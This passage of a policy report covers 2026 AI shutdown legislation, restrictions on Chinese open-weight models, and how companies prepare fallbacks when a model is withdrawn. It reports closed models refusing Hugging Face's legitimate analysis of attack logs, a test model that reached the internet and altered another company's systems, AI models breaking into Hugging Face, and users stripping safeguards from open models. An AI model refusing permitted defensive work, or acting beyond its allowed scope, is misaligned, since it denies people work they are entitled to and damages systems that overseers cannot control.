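|---|---|---|---|
| **A bypass like the one in June** | Probably no order without a real incident | Possible if the Commission has serious concerns | Only if a judge finds a catastrophe imminent |
| **A rogue hosted model** | DHS can order a shutdown, but perhaps not during testing | The Commission can ask for withdrawal, with no set timetable | A judge can halt it if the expected harm is large enough |
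| **An open-weight model** | Large commercial hosts can be ordered to stop | The developer can be asked to recall it | A judge can block the release, if Commerce acts in time |

Safety advocates thought the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check a company's models. The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

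The test partly answers Calvin's objection, since a judge can block a model only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The lack of deference is a bigger problem, because Commerce would have to make a detailed technical case, perhaps within a day or two, against a company that knows its model far better. If Commerce lost, no other agency could step in. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

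Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it. Requiring a judge's approval could still be a good idea, particularly after an order that rested on doubtful legal authority and unpublished evidence. But a law could let officials impose a short emergency order first and then require them to justify it in court.

Hashim and other critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Politico reported that it would also let the government stop the deployment of risky models, and it sets stricter requirements for evaluators than Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the company had shared its draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include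 everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, but that would not change the court procedure.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, called for an independent agency to handle urgent AI threats. The agency could review a threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. It would have to obtain independent validation and publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

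The agency would match the remedy to the problem. For a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, it could require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could limit access and require more detailed logs. If people could get past the safeguards on a dangerous capability, it could restrict the model until the developer fixed them. Only an acute national security threat would justify the full emergency procedure.

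In June, though, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Graduated remedies don't settle such a disagreement, but they do require a third party to examine the evidence and record a conclusion, which would have been a considerable improvement.

Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already examined before release. The agency would need enough experts to do this. The government's existing testing centre, CAISI, has completed more than 40 evaluations, but Rasser put its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Without more staff and funding, the agency might be able to do little more in a quick review than choose between the company's account and its accuser's.

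Customers have a direct interest in these milder remedies. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a sudden government shutdown could endanger the operations of businesses that have no replacement model ready. If a regulator disabled only a model's hacking abilities, a company that uses the model to answer support emails might hardly notice.

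### How quickly developers can stop a model

Any of these orders would work only if the developer or host could carry it out. Anthropic's response in June shows that a provider can comply the same day, but it does not show how fast a provider could stop a model that was actively causing damage.

Suppose a developer could halt an agent's output within 35 seconds of an order, which would be fast compared with any government procedure. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the agent could still write about 3,500 tokens in that time, enough for a few hundred lines of code. A thousand agents could write about 3.5 million tokens. A halt also can't undo what the agents have already done, such as sending an email or changing a password on another company's server.

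The shutdown time starts only when somebody gives the order. If engineers take six hours to notice a problem and another hour to agree on what to do, cutting the shutdown time from 35 seconds to five would make almost no difference. Better monitoring would save more time, as would deciding in advance who can stop a job without asking permission.

Developers of the most powerful models currently have no legal duty to keep a working shutdown capability, according to Lieu's office. The Kill Switch Act would require one for released models. The office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. The bill does not expressly require companies to practise using the capability, so the first full test might come in an emergency, though DHS could require regular drills when it writes the rules.

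## The dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models, July to December 2026

None of the proposed shutdown laws offered a way to stop copies of an open-weight model on private machines. This became a pressing problem for Washington in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. According to Sharma, independent measures placed the model within one generation of the best American models.

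*Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that K3 had rattled investors and that policymakers had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Policymakers worried that attackers might use the model to break into American systems and that Chinese developers might overtake their American competitors. Some officials also wanted to retaliate because they believed Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

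The worry that sensitive data will flow to Beijing applies mainly to Moonshot's own hosted service. A company that runs K3 on its own servers doesn't have to send Moonshot any data.

### What each restriction could reach

In late July the administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The government could also stop buying products that use the models, or publish a security warning and let customers decide whether to use them.

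| Measure | Whom it binds | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity List** | Companies that supply Moonshot with chips, software or other controlled goods | K3's weights and the people using them |
| **Sanctions** | Americans who deal with Moonshot | Users who need nothing more from Moonshot |
| **Liability for hosts** | American companies that serve or distribute the model | Foreign hosts and private copies |
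| **Procurement ban** | Public bodies and possibly their contractors | Everyone else |
| **Security warning** | Nobody, though cautious customers may follow it | Anyone who ignores it |

Companies need a licence to supply American technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List, but the list doesn't restrict what comes from those organisations. The US Commerce Department added the Chinese developer Z.ai to the list in January 2025, under its other name, Zhipu. Z.ai still published its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and Americans could download and run it.

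Listing a company can also strain diplomatic relations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Sanctions could affect hosting indirectly, because K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, a large American host without an agreement could not lawfully get one. Small hosts and private users don't need an agreement, so they could keep using the model.

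Making hosts liable would stop the most use of K3, since few people own enough computing power to run so large a model themselves. But the government would have to decide which models count as Chinese. An American company might fine-tune K3 for medical questions and rename it, and some of Southeast Asia's main regional models are built on a mixture of American and Chinese ones. Hosts could make small changes to get around a rule that covered only files identical to Moonshot's, but if the rule covered every model derived from them, a cautious host might drop models whose origins it couldn't establish.

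Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone can copy them. The advanced chips needed to train the next model are a better one, since few companies make them and they are hard to replace. Large companies that host models are also a better chokepoint, though a rule about which domestic customers they may serve would need a different legal basis from export control.

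The law may also protect downloads. Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for weights either way. A host might have a weaker claim than a researcher who publishes a model, but either could delay a restriction by suing.

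### What Washington had adopted by December

By early December the administration had apparently neither listed Moonshot nor made hosts liable for serving its models. The restrictions Congress had enacted by September all worked through government purchasing. For example, the defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Seven senators compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that the United States has been removing from its telephone networks. Congress first provided $1.9 billion for the removal, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished six years later. A model is usually easier to replace than a radio mast, at least before an organisation has built much of its software around it. But although the government can find its own radio masts and software, it has no list of private computers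 that hold K3.

The main new restriction was on chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences to supply such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explained that the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in other countries.

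The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order against Anthropic because its condition applies to the chips in the data centre, which are physical goods that Commerce already controls.

Commerce also added seven companies to the Entity List in late November, including the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. None of the seven develops models. Commerce cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, but did not say they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

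Neither measure affects copies of K3 that people already have, but both could delay its successors. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but American companies' safeguards against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's depends on losing all overseas access, which a licensing rule may not cause.

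### The industry letter

On 24 July technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, but its signers were plainly responding to talk of a ban.

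The signers made four main claims:

- **Access.** Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices.
- **Competition.** Open models create rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, which lowers prices.
- **Control.** Customers can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one provider.
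- **Security.** More people can look for flaws, and defenders can get models as capable as those that attackers use.

They accepted that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The June suspension is good evidence for the second point, but it does not show that open models are safer, since they can better protect a customer against a cut-off and still leave everyone more exposed to misuse.

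Many signers would profit from open models. Nvidia sells most of the chips needed to run them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers. Replit, which builds a coding tool on other companies' models, could benefit from cheaper ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

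OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because the company earns most of its money from closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared more government control over which models companies may offer. It already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6. Signing also carried little commercial risk if OpenAI expected customers to keep paying for its best models.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days earlier, David Sacks had written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such accusations by saying he had "never advocated" for a ban on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He called a ban protectionist and ineffective.

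Anthropic instead called for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian countries, stopping industrial-scale distillation and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei also disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

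Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because limits on distillation and chips would slow competitors that undercut its prices. The letter's signers defended distillation as a normal technique and asked policymakers to use narrower laws against unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. Both sides opposed a ban and differed mainly over what should happen before publication and who should be able to train the next model.

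### Review before release

Meanwhile, the administration was setting up a voluntary programme to review advanced models before release. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the programme apparently left out open-weight models, partly because of the industry's campaign. He agreed with the campaign that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but argued that they should face the same review as closed ones. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also rejected both imposing a ban and ignoring the risks.

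In MacCarthy's best example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during security testing because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta can still withdraw or correct 1.1, but it could not do so with 1.2 once the weights were public, so it would be strange to review 1.1 and exempt 1.2 for being open-weight.

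Critics of such reviews point out that users can strip the safeguards from a published model, sometimes within minutes, so the government would be testing a different model from the one criminals use. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, though a provider can shut down an altered version that it hosts. A better answer would be for reviewers to remove the safeguards themselves and judge the model on what it can do without them.

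A review also needs consequences for models that fail. MacCarthy would ban dangerous models and enforce the ban through distribution sites and cloud companies. He accepts that this would only drive the models underground, but thinks it would deter ordinary companies and users, as bans on other illegal material do. The failed takedowns described earlier suggest that a ban would deter casual users but not skilled attackers.

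American reviewers could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing, but the United States could require models to pass a review before entering the American market. MacCarthy thinks this would also give the United States more influence in safety talks with China. Moonshot might accept tests to reach American customers, though it would have less reason to if most of its revenue came from elsewhere.

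Reviewers can keep testing a closed model after release because its provider can withdraw it if they find a problem. A review of an open model would be more urgent, but still possible. Moonshot waited 11 days between announcing K3 and publishing its weights, and Replit was already testing the model during that time. Reviewers could have tested it then too, while Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights.

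### Hugging Face and the models that refused

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave opponents of restrictions an example of a defender who needed a Chinese model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

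Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack logs, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to leading closed models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the company's account quoted by The Stack. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", Fortune (2026) reported.

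The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers, which kept the logs and stolen credentials inside the company. The model helped them reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare "a capable model you can run on your own infrastructure" before an attack, as quoted by SC Media.

Hugging Face still had its account, but for this task the refusals had much the same effect as losing it. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 two weeks earlier, which may have contributed, although Opus also refused. A provider that looks only at the text can't easily tell an investigator studying an attack from the attacker.

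Sacks concluded that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. He said that K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. But a model that will analyse malicious code for Hugging Face may also improve it for a criminal. The case shows that blunt safeguards can hurt defenders during an emergency, but one incident isn't enough to establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

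Closed providers could prevent the refusals by checking defenders' identities in advance and giving them a version of the model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did for its Glasswing partners. Defenders would still have to send stolen credentials to another company, and the provider would still decide who counts as a defender.

If a restriction on hosts had covered only companies that offer Chinese models to others, Hugging Face could have kept using GLM-5.2 internally but might have had to remove it from its public site. Other victims would then have found it harder to get the model that Hugging Face had recommended they prepare.

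### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that can't recall a model can try to make it less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot tried this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

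If the score is the share of tasks completed, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. This shows that a developer can deliberately give up some dangerous ability and still publish a leading open model. But the filtered model, K3.1 Pro, was still a much better hacking tool than its predecessor. It scored 48 points higher, which is 83 percent of the 57.5 points it would have gained without filtering.

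The overall score also doesn't show which abilities were lost. A drop of 9.5 points could matter a great deal if the model now fails at the hardest attacks, but would matter very little if it fails at routine tasks that an attacker can do with ordinary tools.

Filtering a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just removing its refusals to share what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on data without certain biological information. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

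Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out of a model than biology knowledge. A model that can analyze how programs work and find ordinary bugs already has much of the ability needed to attack software, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the model's ability to program. An attacker can also give the model manuals and examples of malicious code. Moonshot's result would be more reassuring if testers had tried to restore the lost ability and found it expensive.

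### How long a closed model's switch withholds a capability

Shutting down a closed model keeps a dangerous capability from people only until an open model can do the same thing. Sharma put that lag at "one generation", which doesn't specify a length of time. The security specialists who protested against the June suspension said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and in 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* had estimated the lag at less than a year.

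Withdrawing a closed model withholds its capability only until an open model matches it. If an open model will match the closed model six months after its release, and the developer discovers a danger and withdraws the closed model after four months, the withdrawal withholds the capability for two months. The table gives other combinations, assuming that nobody steals the weights.

| Gap between closed and open models | Withdrawn at release | Withdrawn after 3 months | Withdrawn after 6 months |
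|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| **6 months** | 6 months | 3 months | 0 |
| **12 months** | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

Even three months can help if software companies use the time to fix flaws or health authorities use it to prepare. But if a developer takes six months to notice a danger, switching off its model may no longer withhold anything. Close monitoring just after release therefore makes the switch more useful.

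The overall gap can also be misleading about a particular danger. If Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could already find the software flaws at issue in June, there was no gap for that ability. Filtering can have the opposite effect, leaving an open model close to the frontier in most subjects but further behind in the one its developer left out of the training data.

The November chip rule could widen the gap between open-weight and closed models if it makes releases less frequent. Suppose each new model from an open-weight developer matches closed models that are four months old at the time of its release. The gap would grow to ten months before the next release if the developer releases a model every six months, and to 16 months if it releases one every 12 months. Other developers, including American ones that the rule doesn't restrict, may publish models in between, so the real effect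 could be smaller. Just Security similarly argued in August that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

Beijing is also reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese developers' most advanced models. Foreign users would keep K3 and any other models they had downloaded, but they might have to use later models through Chinese companies' hosted services, which those companies can switch off.

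## How customers prepare for losing a model

A company that uses a hosted model can't stop the developer or a government from withdrawing it, but the company can shorten its time without a replacement. The measures in use by late 2026 protect against different kinds of loss.

| Measure | Helps when | Doesn't help when |
|---|---|---|
| **Several providers behind one router** | One provider fails or closes the account | An order or outage affects all of them, or the router fails |
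| **Fixed model version** | The developer changes how its newest model behaves | The developer retires or withdraws that version |
| **Self-hosted open-weight model** | Outside providers stop serving the company | The company lacks the chips or staff to run it |
| **Regional hosting** | A distant data centre fails, or the law requires data to stay local | The developer withdraws the model everywhere |
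| **Contract terms** | The provider wants to leave for business reasons | A government forbids the service |
| **Escrow** | The supplier goes bankrupt | The supplier is solvent but under a government order |
| **Rehearsed exit** | Staff have to move to a fallback quickly | The company has no fallback to move to |

### Routers and fixed versions

A router is software that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models. It holds account keys for several providers and translates each request into that provider's format. If one provider returns an error or takes too long, the router can try another. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes a portal that JPMorgan built for more than 200,000 employees so that the bank would not "be beholden to any one model provider".

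A company with a router can still switch models too late. Somebody has to choose a replacement, test it and set when the router should use it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official retirements, had two people check a sample of 300, and corrected the estimates for mislabelled changes. About 82 percent of the real moves came after the old model had shut down. In the uncorrected figures, 70 percent of projects that already had a router or something similar moved late, compared with 72 percent of those without one.

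Some of these late moves did not follow a breakdown. Only about 40 percent were clearly repairs to working products, and some of the other projects may have been abandoned or little used. But failures can go unnoticed. One app that identified animal breeds had an error handler that returned "Golden Retriever" whenever the retired model failed to respond.

After the June 2026 suspension, Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to list every workflow that names a specific model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gave similar advice in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and added that companies should check their legal obligations before rerouting work. Otherwise, a hospital's router might keep a service running by sending patient records to a provider the hospital has no right to use.

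Customers who request a fixed version of a model still need to check it, because the provider can change the software and machines that run it, and the model's behavior may change as a result. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic tests and continuous monitoring in addition to fixing the version. In a small trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a hidden change as the cause, but the failure could have been chance, since models often give different answers to the same request.

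### Self-hosting and regional hosting

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it when every outside provider stops. Hugging Face used one in July 2026 after closed models refused to analyse an attack. The company can also keep old versions for as long as it likes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) showed in a proof of concept that software could identify requests a new version was likely to get wrong and send them to the old one. A customer of a hosted model can use the old version this way only until the developer retires it.

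Regional hosting means running the model in the customer's own country or a nearby one. It did not protect customers from the June suspension, which was worldwide. A local company that hosts an open-weight model would be safer from a foreign order, but its customers would still depend on that company and on their own government.

Regional requirements can also rule out the best fallback. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The most accurate finalist, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was available in only one of four overseas regions. Verint chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most of the work because it was the only finalist available in all four.

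### Contracts, escrow and rehearsals

A contract can require a provider to give notice of termination and to keep the service running while the customer moves to a replacement, as European rules do for banks' critical functions. It can also limit the provider's right to terminate when the customer changes owners, which would have helped Cursor.

Kim's results suggest that longer notice helps. OpenAI gave developers a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, and only about 13 percent of their moves were late. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of moves were late. But 97 percent of moves from an early GPT-4 vision model were late even though OpenAI gave six months' notice. Leaving the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code instead of just changing a model's name, which may have made them plan earlier.

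In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to customers under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. A developer could deposit a model's weights too, but customers would also need the software and chips to run them. The leading AI labs don't appear to offer this, and they have good reason not to, since a customer who received the weights could copy them. An order that stopped a lab from supplying a model might also apply to an escrow company in the same country. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but this doesn't give customers access to them.

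A company can rehearse losing its main model by sending some of its real work to the fallback model for a day and seeing what fails. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested whether a router could move conversations from an OpenAI model to Claude with their history intact. The test was also meant to include Google's Gemini, but the free account allowed only 15 requests a minute, far too few for a test with 100 running at once, and the router's retries made the problem worse. A paid account would have allowed more, but a company could easily run into a similar limit on the day it loses its main model, when many other customers are switching too.

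### What ties an application to one model

Changing the model's name in a program takes seconds, but much of the program may depend on how the old model behaved:

- **Prompts**, the written instructions sent with each request, often contain wording that somebody added to prevent one model's particular mistakes.
- **Tool calls**, in which a model asks a program to look something up or take an action, have to follow an exact format.
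- **Fine-tuning** doesn't carry over, so a company has to repeat it on the replacement.
- **Stored context** includes past conversations and searchable documents. Many systems index documents as lists of numbers calculated by one model, and have to recalculate them all for another.
- **Evaluation sets**, the test questions used to check a model, may concentrate on the old model's weaknesses and miss those of the new one.

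*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that programmers can keep prompts, tests and project rules as ordinary files, while memories stored in a provider's account are harder to move elsewhere.

Kim measured how much code developers changed when they moved:

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts only** | 2 | 6 |
| **Tools or agents** | 5 | 63 |
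| **Document search** | 7 | 155 |
| **Fine-tuned model** | 14 | 693 |

Software sorted the applications into these groups, and only 62 applications used fine-tuning. Among the moves that people checked by hand, the three more complex groups were closer together, at 224 to 411 lines of code. These counts also leave out time spent testing the new model, which could easily exceed the time spent on the code.

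### How much a new version changes

Even the same developer's next model can do worse on some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions on advanced knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a change in a question's success rate only if it was statistically reliable and at least 20 percentage points. In each comparison, between 12 and 24 percent of the questions showed such a change. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on mathematics overall, but did reliably worse on 6 percent of the problems.

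GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict marking, though the two scored almost the same when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

A newer model can be worse at tasks that require it to take actions. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a test of 711 business tasks in which a model had to leave a database in exactly the right state. The GPT-5.6 models scored 3.7 to 8.7 points below GPT-5.5, even though they did better on most public tests. They often found the right information and then did too much, for example by creating a duplicate support ticket. Toloka sells AI evaluations. It also tested the models in different months, so it couldn't rule out changes in how OpenAI was running them. The other 11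 upgrades it compared within a model family all improved the score, so the result is better evidence for testing upgrades than for avoiding them.

A company that loses its newest model may have to go back to an older one, as many Fable 5 users did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results, changing only the model's name. It found that going back after a successful upgrade can break substantially more than the upgrade did. A company should therefore test the older model again with its current prompts, even if that combination worked well a year ago.

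### Moving prompts between models

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts written for one model often work less well on another. On a test of short programming problems, GPT-5 scored 99.4 percent with its best prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7 percent with the same prompt and 79.5 percent with one written for Llama. Of the 31 points lost in the move, about 20 came from using a weaker model and 11 from reusing GPT-5's prompt.

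Other results are less discouraging. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 combinations in which a prompt written for one model was used on another. Results improved in 31 combinations, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using prompts written for another model lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by only 1.4 percent on average, although about a tenth of individual answers changed.

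Wang and colleagues compared a borrowed prompt with the best one they could find for the new model, whereas the other two studies compared it with using no borrowed prompt. A borrowed prompt can therefore be useful and still leave room for improvement. In an emergency, a company mainly needs to know whether its existing prompt works well enough, and it can look for the best one later.

Casey and colleagues report that Verint's old prompt carried over "surprisingly well" and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Output format was a bigger problem. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models failed because they could not consistently produce the structured output that Verint's software needed. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but examples of correct output fixed it. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, which used 128,000 labelled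 examples, also found that general instructions transferred reliably between models but output formats needed adjustment. Its automatic translation cut manual revisions by 97 percent.

Practice can make a move much faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio spent a couple of months on its first migration, but a structured process cut this to a couple of weeks. Experience alone doesn't seem to make developers start earlier. In the 85 projects Kim found that had been through more than one retirement, 73 percent of moves were late, both the first time and afterwards. Developers did fix the problem sooner in later retirements, typically 22 days after the shutdown instead of 45.

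### What companies say in surveys

Most large companies now use several models, but the main surveys all come from firms with a financial interest in the subject. The investment firm a16z, which owns part of OpenAI, commissioned a survey of 100 executives at very large companies. It found that 81 percent used or were testing at least three model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). In a16z's previous survey (2025), 37 percent were using five or more models, up from 29 percent.

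Few companies seem to leave a provider altogether. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same one, according to Costa. Kim found that only 8 percent of developers who named a replacement for a retired model had switched to another company. Another 16 percent had added a second provider and kept the first.

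Zapier, which sells software for connecting apps and AI models, paid for a survey of 542 American executives. Flanigan (2026) reports in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* that 89 percent thought they could change AI supplier within four weeks. Two thirds had already tried, and 58 percent of those said the move had failed or taken much more effort than expected. To reduce their dependence, 44 percent used several suppliers, 42 percent had contingency plans, 35 percent used open-source alternatives and 29 percent negotiated shorter or more flexible contracts.

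*The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a survey of 1,000 executives worldwide by the IBM Institute for Business Value and the research firm Oxford Economics. In the survey, 56 percent said moving their core AI systems to another supplier would take at least six months, and 81 percent expected severe or critical effects if their main supplier had a seven-day outage. IBM sells products meant to reduce dependence on AI suppliers.

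The Zapier and IBM estimates of switching time are hard to reconcile. Executives in Zapier's survey may have been thinking about replacing a chatbot, while those in IBM's may have been thinking about replacing a whole system. The experience of Zapier's own respondents suggests that four weeks is too optimistic for many companies.

A company that uses several models may still have no fallback. IBM found that companies had several suppliers mainly because departments had chosen them separately, and that reducing risk was the least important reason. Neither IBM nor Zapier reported how many companies had tested a fallback under realistic conditions, which would be more useful to know than how many suppliers they had.

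### What a fallback is worth

A company can estimate how much to spend on a fallback with a simple rule:

**p × L × (d₀ − d₁) > K**

A fallback is worth buying if p × L × (d₀ − d₁) is greater than K. Here p is the chance of losing the model in a given year, L is the loss per day without a working model, d₀ is the number of days the company would be down without a fallback, d₁ is the number with one, and K is the yearly cost of the fallback.

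Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of losing its model each year, and each day without it costs $50,000. A fallback would cut the downtime from 18 days, the length of the June restrictions, to two. Avoiding those 16 days would save $800,000, so at a 10 percent chance the fallback is worth up to $80,000 a year.

This assumes that the fallback is as good as the original model. If the fallback's mistakes cost an extra $10,000 a day, it saves only $40,000 a day and is worth $64,000 a year. The table shows what happens when one assumption in the original example changes.

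| Changed assumption | Most the fallback is worth per year |
|---|---|
| **None** | $80,000 |
| **The fallback's mistakes cost $10,000 a day** | $64,000 |
| **Nobody has tested it, so it takes 12 days to start** | $30,000 |
| **The yearly chance of loss is 2 percent** | $16,000 |
| **The model never returns, and an unprepared move takes 180 days** | $890,000 |

Testing the fallback is worth $50,000 a year in this example, because it cuts the time needed to start the fallback from 12 days to two. The figure for a 180-day move is probably too high, since employees would find other ways to do some of the work in that time.

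Nobody has enough experience to estimate well how likely a company is to lose a model. A company can instead calculate how likely the loss would have to be to justify paying for a fallback. If a fallback of equal quality costs $40,000 a year and would save $800,000 if the model were lost, the threshold is 5 percent a year. Managers can then discuss whether the real risk is higher.

The loss in performance from switching to a weaker model is easier to measure in advance. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests choosing the next-best model from a different provider and using the gap in their scores as a measure of that loss. A bank would still have to run the second model on its own cases to find out how switching would affect the amount of fraud missed or the number of customers blocked.

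### When the fallback fails too

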